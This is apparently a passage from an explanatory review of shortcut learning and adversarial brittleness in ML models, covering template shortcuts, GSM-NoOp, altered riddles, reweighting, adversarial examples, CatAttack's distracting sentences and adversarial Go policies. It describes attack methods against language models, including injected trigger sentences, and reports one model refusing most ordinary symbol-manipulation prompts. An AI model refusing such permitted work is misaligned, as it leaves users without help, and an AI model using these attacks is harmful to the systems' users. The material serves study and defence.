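Current language models learn from far more varied text, but a shortcut can still arise if some sentence patterns occur mainly with one kind of question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, is an adverb followed by a verb, a name and a participle. If most questions with this template are about geography, a model may learn to name a country in response to any question with the template, whatever the words mean.

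To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. The facts fell into 17 categories, such as the country of a place or the genre of a book, each with its own template. The researchers then changed the prompts and counted how often the model still gave the right name. The table shows the five kinds of prompt, with the researchers' illustrations, and the scores of the 13-billion-parameter Instruct model. The last column gives the scores for prompts that used a template from another category.

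| Prompt | Illustration | Own template | Another category's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same grammar | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same grammar | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

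The models therefore depended heavily on the template, and the larger ones depended on it about as much as the smallest. Larger models did handle paraphrases of the familiar prompts better, with scores rising from 0.53 for the smallest Instruct model to 0.84 for the largest.

In the paper's most striking example, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". This was not typical, because the largest Instruct model gave the expected answer to only 13% of such nonsense prompts. The antonym prompts do not always reverse the meaning, which weakens what otherwise looks like better evidence that grammar can override meaning. The actual prompts were statements for the model to complete. In one case, the original wording was that a place has "a fundamental association with" a country, and the antonym wording was that it appears to "lack a superficial detachment". Something that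 lacks a detachment is still attached, so the usual country would be a reasonable answer.

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues worded every template as a neutral statement that one thing is related to another, so that the words would not reveal the category. But Ontario is related to many things, including Toronto, Canada and the Ottawa River. When a prompt about Ontario uses another category's template, its wording doesn't indicate which of these the researchers want. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to choose the kind of answer from the grammar alone, but not that it would ignore a question that clearly asked for a different kind.

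The researchers also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of fine-tuning data with fixed templates. These included judging the mood of short messages (Sentiment140) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI). For each example, they treated a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar otherwise. The table shows the scores when they replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

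| Model | Sentiment140, familiar | Sentiment140, unfamiliar | E-SNLI, familiar | E-SNLI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Three of the models did much worse on the unfamiliar templates. Llama's scores barely changed, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to memorised answers.

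However, the sorting procedure would produce a gap for almost any model. A template on which the model has just failed will usually cause errors again after a few words are replaced with synonyms, whether the problem is its grammar, an awkward word or an unclear instruction. Some results also conflict with the explanation that the model relies on a grammatical shortcut. On the familiar E-SNLI templates, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with antonyms and 0.44 with synonyms, although both have the same grammar. The samples may also be very small, since Llama's Sentiment140 scores on familiar templates are all multiples of one-sixth.

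OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models that the researchers know was trained on these tasks, and they call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models. The controlled experiment shows that fine-tuning can create a link between grammar and the kind of answer, but it remains unclear how often such links cause errors in existing models.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

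On school arithmetic problems, a model may also take a shortcut by copying a familiar solution instead of working out what the question requires. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

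Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Each model's accuracy also varied across the 50 sets of 100 problems, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

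Their other main test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Scores fell by up to 65%. GPT-4o's went from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post about a later retest. A shortcut could explain this. Nearly every number in a school problem belongs in the calculation, so a model can learn to use all of them, whether or not they matter.

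The results for new numbers are weaker than they first appeared. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that some variation between sets is inevitable. If a model answers 80% of problems correctly and its answers are independent, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points, more than the differences that Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasised.

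The new problems may also involve harder arithmetic. One original problem has a total of 62 toys, but its template only allows totals between 100 and 500. Using a separate addition test, ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original ones. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, though one template may not be representative.

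ICLR Blogposts compared only each model's total scores and found that 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a more sensitive method, comparing each problem with its own variants. They found a significant change in eight models, although one of the 20 would be expected to show a significant change by chance. They also confirmed that the numbers in the new problems were larger overall, and when they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

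Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with four other prompt formats to find out why their scores had changed. Phi-2's difficulty disappeared when it could write Python code, so arithmetic was the likely cause. Gemma-2b's disappeared when it was prompted to list the given quantities first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

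The effect of irrelevant clauses is much better established. An ICLR Blogposts article found that all 25 models, including o1-mini and o1-preview, did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp. However, the added clauses may not have been irrelevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may want to leave them out of the count. If the correct answer is uncertain, an answer that differs from the benchmark's does not prove that the model used a shortcut.

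The forum post reports a retest with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so the testers had Opus write new ones for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and classified only 117 as irrelevant. On these problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

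The check may have been too strict. It rightly removed a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were actually worth two points instead of three, which would change the total. But it also removed one about how much the same bags had contained last season, which most people would ignore. Since a language model decided which clauses to keep, it may have removed the ones most likely to mislead language models. A second check, by Opus, disagreed with the first on many clauses, but the drop in accuracy was again indistinguishable from zero. With 117 problems and an accuracy of about 95%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so there could still be a small drop.

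The retest therefore suggests that the newer models usually ignore plainly irrelevant clauses. Determining how much of the original drop came from ambiguity would require the original clauses.

### Riddles without a trick

Questions that look like riddles usually have a trick answer, so a model can learn to look for a trick whenever it recognises the form. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the web and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive on Friday, spend three days in town and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

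The researchers gave nine models the original and altered versions of every riddle, ten times each. They also gave 100 adults three original riddles and three altered ones each. The models were right on 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people were right on 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had treated the riddle as if it still contained a trick.

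To find out whether the models remembered the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and told them to continue it word for word. The table compares the results with accuracy.

| Model or group | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Accuracy on riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
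| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | Not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Better recall of a riddle was associated with more correct answers to the original and fewer to its altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. A model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle would therefore have a chance of about 43% if its recall of the original were one standard deviation higher. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Opus and still answered most of the altered ones correctly, so remembering the original does not make the error inevitable.

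This is the strongest recent evidence of a shortcut in large models, because the same models do well when a riddle's form is a good guide to its answer and badly when it is not. Difficulty cannot explain the pattern, since people found the altered riddles easier, even though they also read the wording "How is this possible?", which suggests a puzzle.

The comparison with people has a weakness, however, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, while the models had clearly been trained on many of them. A person who has heard the riddle about the cowboy might also answer "Friday is the horse" before noticing the change.

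The models also had to give one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that none used a thinking mode. A long chain of thought might help a model notice that the problem no longer contains the trick. But reasoning models still gave unstable answers to the Alice problems, so thinking may reduce this kind of error but not eliminate it.

### Reweighting the groups

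If a developer knows the shortcut, the simplest remedy is to give more weight to the examples that contradict it. In the worked example, 950 of the 1,000 training photographs have a matching background. Giving each of the other 50 a weight of 19 makes the two groups count equally. The background rule then has a weighted accuracy of 50% and the shape rule 90%, so training favours the shape.

Sagawa and colleagues used a related method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Instead of the average loss over all examples, training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

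max(R₁, R₂, …, R_G),

where R₁ to R_G are the average losses in the G groups. For a large network this is often not enough. The network can memorise all the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the method has little left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorisation, for example by penalising large parameters. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.0% to 84.6%, while the average stayed at 96.6%.

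Group methods depend on the rare examples in training being typical of those in later data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of species within the smallest group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy dropped considerably for most existing methods. It fell by about 34.7% for PDE, which had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original data. A model can therefore learn to ignore the background and still fail on waterbirds unlike the few shown on land in its training data.

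### Changing the training data

New examples can also break the link between the shortcut and the answer. Suppose a developer adds photographs in which the background matches the bird only half the time. If these make up a share q of the training data, the background is right in

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q

of all cases. This falls below 90%, the accuracy of the shape rule, once q exceeds about 11%. A modest number of new photographs can therefore change which rule is best, though simplicity bias may mean that a real network needs more.

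McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tried this with language by adding sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training data. The retrained models did much better on HANS. In such examples, the shortcut and the answer have to vary independently. If all the new sentence pairs with overlapping words had the answer "does not follow", a model could learn a new shortcut.

Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the phrasing within each subject to prevent shortcuts based on grammar, so that no sentence pattern belongs to one kind of question. This follows from their explanation, but they did not test it. Fascendini and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on problems whose form and content call for different strategies, but leave open whether the benefit would extend beyond riddles. The earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B is a reason for caution, because fine-tuning on the original Alice problem did little to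 improve performance on the version with both Alice and Bob.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

All these remedies require someone to identify the shortcut first. Waterbirds comes with a background label for every image, but a real collection of photographs may have no such labels, and the spurious feature may be one that nobody has thought of or that people cannot perceive.

Some methods try to find the contradicting examples automatically. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the worked example, a first model that relied on the background would be wrong on exactly the 50 mismatched photographs, so the second would give extra weight to the right examples without anyone having labelled a background. But the first model would also be wrong on many photographs with incorrect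 labels. If 20 of the 950 matching photographs were mislabelled, more than a quarter of the extra weight would go to mislabelled photographs. The method also needs a smaller validation set with group labels to choose settings such as how long to train the first model, so it reduces but does not eliminate the need to know the shortcut.

The problem is harder for language models, because almost any regularity in a large body of text could serve as a shortcut. Developers can balance their data for the regularities they have thought of, such as word overlap or sentence patterns. For the rest, they can only look for errors that follow a pattern, guess which feature is responsible, and test the guess by changing that feature while keeping the correct answer the same.

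## Adversarial brittleness

A tester can use an algorithm to search for inputs that cause errors, instead of guessing which feature misleads a model. Such searches often succeed even with models that rarely fail in ordinary tests. In the best-known cases, researchers changed photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but accurate image classifiers mislabelled them.

### Worst-case and average-case error

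Let x be an input with the correct answer y. The allowed set A(x) contains x and those changed versions of it that still have the answer y. An adversarial example is the version in A(x) with the highest loss, provided that the model gets it wrong. The adversarial risk of a model f is

R_adv(f, P) = the expected value of [max of ℓ(f(x′), Y) over all x′ in A(X)] when the pair (X, Y) comes from P.

Average-case risk uses a randomly chosen x′ instead of the worst one, so it can be much lower than worst-case risk. Suppose every input has 1,000 allowed versions and the model fails on exactly one of them. Its error rate is 0.1% on random versions and 100% in the worst case.

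A search can rarely examine the whole allowed set, so in practice researchers use the term "adversarial example" for any failing input the search finds. The measured error is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a better search might find more failures.

For images, the allowed set usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 4/255 allows each pixel to change by up to four steps. This is too little to turn a dog into a cat, so the correct label stays the same. A computer can also easily check whether an image meets the condition.

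The size of an edit to a text does not show whether the correct answer has changed. Replacing "at least" with "at most" can change the answer, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing it. An added sentence may be irrelevant, or it may supply information that changes the answer. Someone therefore has to judge whether each edited text still has the same correct answer. If they wrongly decide that it does, a correct response will look like a failure.

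### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model can have this weakness. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

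ε × m × n.

Take an image of 100 × 100 pixels, so that n is 10,000, with weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.01. The score then moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only

ε × m × √n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.01.

Suppose the model answers "dog" when the score is positive, and a photograph of a dog scores 0.5. The chosen change lowers the score to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong. A random change would have to be 50 times its typical size to make the answer wrong, so testing the model on noisy images would almost never reveal the problem. The chosen change moves the score √n times as much as a typical random one, where n is the number of inputs, so the gap widens as n grows.

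Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the loss, then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. They tested this on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A network that misclassified about 1% of normal digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones.

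*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their inputs fall into regions within which the output is exactly linear. If the assumption were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the networks were markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This rules out the strict form of the assumption, but many small changes to an input can still add up, because the score can keep moving the same way as the input crosses between regions.

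### Features that people do not notice

The linear account explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the weights respond to real regularities in the data. For a classifier that tells dogs from cats, let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let g(x) be a number that measures some feature of the image x. The feature is useful if y × g(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the allowed limits, to make y × g(x) as low as possible.

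For example, suppose the shape of the ears gives an average of 0.7 and allowed changes can lower it by 0.1, to 0.6. The ear shape is still useful. A faint texture might give an average of 0.3, but if allowed changes can lower it by 0.8, to −0.5, the texture points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training favours any feature that lowers the loss, so the model learns to use both.

To test whether such non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each normal training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the pixels slightly until a normally trained network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, it still looks like a dog with the wrong label. The researchers then trained a new network only on such images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection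 of small pictures in ten classes, and on a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed new class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training data is labelled "cat", a network that relies on the visible animal will misclassify normal dogs as cats. The network was nevertheless right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned from the pixel changes something that also occurs in normal pictures of cats.

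Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to features that generalise well. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because both have learned similar non-robust features from similar data. In support, they found that adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the altered images.

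Several replies qualify this conclusion. Gabriel Goh showed that when the new classes are random, the altered images keep a slight link between their visible features and their labels, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This objection does not apply to the version with fixed classes, where the visible features lead to the wrong answer.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them could not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these results show adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

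Other replies concern what the non-robust features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are broadly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

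The experiment therefore shows that some adversarial changes carry real information about the class, but not what share of them do. It also does not show whether these features are spurious, because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

### Distracting text

Robin Jia and Percy Liang brought adversarial testing to reading comprehension in 2017. They took a passage that answered a question and added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about when a bridge in Prague opened, the added sentence might say when a bridge in Vienna opened. The correct answer stayed the same, but the models of the time often took their answer from the added sentence.

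*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) identified words that strongly influenced a question-answering model, such as "not" and "same", and built phrases from them that added nothing to the question. Four such phrases together reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases made from words with little influence reduced it only to 27.1%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used an automatic search to find single phrases that worked on many passages. These phrases succeeded nearly half the time on one reading model for "who", "when" and "where" questions, and they also worked to some extent on models that the search had not used.

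Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, applied this idea to reasoning models and mathematics. In their method, CatAttack, one language model proposes additions to a problem, and another checks whether DeepSeek-V3 now gets it wrong. The first model then revises its proposal, up to 20 times. DeepSeek-V3 is a conventional model, so searching against it takes less compute than searching against a reasoning model. Of 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3 had solved, the search made it fail 574, and 114 of these altered problems also caused errors in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

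Rajeev and colleagues then checked the successful alterations by hand. Only 60% kept the meaning of the original problem, although the search included a step to filter out changes of meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of the alterations that kept the meaning. If they checked all 114, only about 55 were genuine adversarial examples, which shows that an automatic check of the allowed set can be very unreliable.

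Three sentences taken from the successful attacks can be added to any problem: a reminder to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?". On 225 new problems, R1's error rate was 1.5% without these sentences and 4.5% with them. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

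But the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, so the model had three chances to fail. If R1 has an independent 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, it will make at least one error in three attempts at the unaltered problem with probability

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%.

For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%. The headline result could therefore arise even if the sentences had no effect. Errors are probably not independent, because hard problems tend to cause repeated failures, so the true figure for three plain attempts is likely to be lower. A fair comparison would measure the failure rate over three plain attempts.

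The results for single sentences avoid this difficulty. The misleading question doubled R1's error rate and the advice about saving multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats left it unchanged, although the paper's abstract says that this sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. Doubling a 1.5% error rate on 225 problems raises the number of errors from about three to about seven, so even this evidence is weak. The sentences also made R1's response more than twice as long in 16.2% of cases, though some of this may be ordinary variation between attempts.

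Later studies report larger effects, mostly in weaker or more specialised models. *MSCR* (2025) searched for single-word replacements in mathematics problems. These replacements significantly reduced accuracy in nearly all of the twelve language models tested and also made answers longer. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text. It used full access to the parameters to optimise meaningless prefixes, some only three tokens long, which sharply reduced accuracy. Another language model classified at most about 2% of the three-token prefixes in any test as capable of changing the correct answer, so changes of meaning do not explain the drop.

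### Ordinary changes of format

Models can also be sensitive to changes that were not designed to cause errors, such as a different layout of the same question. This is an average-case weakness, but a test becomes worst-case if it scores each question by its worst result across many formats. For example, a model that is 95% accurate in each of ten formats, with independent errors, has a worst-case accuracy of only about 60%, even though no format is especially difficult.

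*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed transformations to mathematics problems, without searching for ones that would reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most of the prompts that required manipulating symbols. These refusals are failures to help, but they are not evidence of mistakes in reasoning.

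Some of the transformations also require a model to decode the text before solving the problem. In one, the text winds back and forth across the page. Gemini solved 99% of AIME 2024 problems when the text wound horizontally and 65% when it wound vertically, while Qwen3, an open model, fell from 16% to about 1%. A person would also find such text hard to read, so part of the loss comes from decoding it.

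GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lose little accuracy on average, which suggests that they handle most unfamiliar layouts well. These averages do not show how far accuracy could fall on inputs found by an adversarial search. Neither CatAttack nor the study of latent reasoning models ran its search against a leading model from 2026, so the worst-case accuracy of such models on ordinary mathematics is uncertain.

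### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a demanding test of whether worst-case failures disappear once a model becomes good enough, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. In this board game, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a leading open program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

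Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the adversary tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game with a win for the adversary under the scoring rules. Because this win could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers blocked the trick and trained another adversary.

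The new adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. It got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

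The allowed set here consists of every position the adversary can reach by legal moves, rather than small changes to one input. KataGo fails if it loses a game it could have won. The positions that lead to this failure are extremely rare in self-play, so they had little effect on KataGo's average performance.

People can easily see and avoid the trap that KataGo failed to avoid, but the comparison is not quite equal. Nobody can train an opponent on huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of a human player, and human champions may have weaknesses that only such a search would reveal.

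*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had started some of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the architecture. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

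| Defence | New attacker's strategy | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
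| Same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The defences worked against the attacks the programs had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers when it used enough search. The new attackers mostly won with variations on the ring, such as a larger group or a different arrangement of stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned to resist particular arrangements without learning the general danger.

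The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that play as it does. They did not test this explanation. Their results show that very high average skill, even in an adversarial game, does not guarantee good worst-case performance. The defences also helped somewhat by making attacks less reliable and increasing the resources needed for them to succeed.

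### Adversarial training

Alternating attack and defence in Go is one form of adversarial training. In general, the developer minimises the adversarial risk instead of the ordinary risk. At each step, an algorithm searches the allowed set for a harmful version of each training example, and the model learns to give the correct answer to it.

When Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarially altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that rate between 86% and 91%. The linear account predicts this difference, because a random change barely affects the model's score, so the model learns little from it. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on normal digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

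Adversarial training is not guaranteed to improve accuracy on ordinary images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it can reduce that accuracy because it makes the model give up non-robust features that help with those images. They also describe cases in which a model could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the data.

The method requires a lot of computation because each training step includes a search. If the search calculates the effect of every pixel ten times for each image, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as it would without the search. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) cites a particularly large example, an image classifier with about 1 billion parameters that trained on about 5 billion examples. Its accuracy on ImageNet still fell from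 83.9% on normal images to 71% under a standard attack that changed each pixel by at most four brightness steps (ε = 4/255).

Another limit is that the developer has to specify the set of allowed changes in advance. A classifier that resists small changes to each pixel may still fail when someone rotates the image. For text, nobody can list all the changes that preserve an answer, and a model that learns to ignore irrelevant remarks about cats may still follow a misleading hint. Even in Go, where the rules specify every legal move, adversarial training left programs vulnerable to many variations of one attack.

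### Longer reasoning as a defence

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether thinking for longer makes a reasoning model more robust. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for these tasks. In the mathematical tests, the model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

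The researchers varied both the attacker's resources and how long the model reasoned. For a given attack, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, but in some tests it rose first. For example, when the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the model had to solve the problem and then multiply, which it could not do with very little reasoning.

Longer reasoning was a weaker defence when the attacker could optimise the model's internal input vectors directly. It still helped in most of these tests, but the attack succeeded almost every time when the attacker could freely choose enough vectors. Ordinary users do not have this access. An attacker may also be able to induce the model to reason less, which removes the protection.

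Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on ones that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning raised its accuracy on both the altered images and the originals, so part of the gain reflects better recognition in general. The test was fairly mild because nobody had optimised the alterations against o1.

The benefit was less consistent for safety policies with ambiguous boundaries than for these tasks, which all have a clear correct answer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models can benefit too, but that longer reasoning consistently makes models less robust if attackers can access the intermediate steps.

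Longer reasoning also seems to work best alongside other defences. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model can apply its instructions to an attacked input only if it still recognises what the input contains, which is easier when the parts of the input resemble its training data. Less robust models also benefited from longer reasoning when the attacks were weaker and left the input closer to the training data.

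The Go results fit this pattern loosely, since more visits mean more computation before each decision. Against the original KataGo, the ring attack won about 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. Against the December 2023 version, which had trained on ring positions, a newer attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when the number of visits rose only 16-fold. However, these two results come from different attackers, and another attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

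Extra reasoning takes more compute on every request, because nobody knows in advance which inputs are adversarial. Adversarial training uses most of its compute in a single training run, but it protects mainly against the kinds of attack that the developer included in training.

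## Cases that fit more than one category and how to diagnose them

The four kinds of failure have separate criteria, so a single error can fit more than one category. This matters most when the categories suggest different remedies, because an experiment then has to show which cause accounts for most of the errors.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers use faint pixel patterns that people do not notice, and that some of these patterns help them classify normal images correctly. Suppose a classifier relies on a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats. If an attacker adds that texture to a picture of a dog, the classifier labels it "cat".

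If an attacker adds a texture that people cannot see to a picture of a dog and a classifier then labels it "cat", the failure is adversarial because someone searched for the change and the correct answer is still "dog". The texture is arguably also a spurious feature, because it predicts "cat" in the training data but appears with dogs in the attacker's pictures. The objection is that a feature is spurious only if its link with the correct answer changes in a setting where people will use the model, whether or not people can see the feature. If nobody attacks the classifier, the texture may be as reliable as the shape of the ears.

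Testing whether the texture still predicts "cat" in unaltered photographs from several new sources would help to settle this. If it does so about equally well in all of them, it is spurious only under attack, and training the model to ignore it could lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. If the link disappears in photographs from a different camera, the texture is spurious in ordinary use too, and users would have met the problem even without an attack.

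### An irrelevant sentence

One of the sentences that CatAttack adds to mathematics problems is a reminder to save at least 20% of one's earnings. If this sentence makes a model answer a problem incorrectly, the failure is adversarial when someone found the sentence by searching for text that causes errors, but not when a user accidentally copied it from a web page along with the problem.

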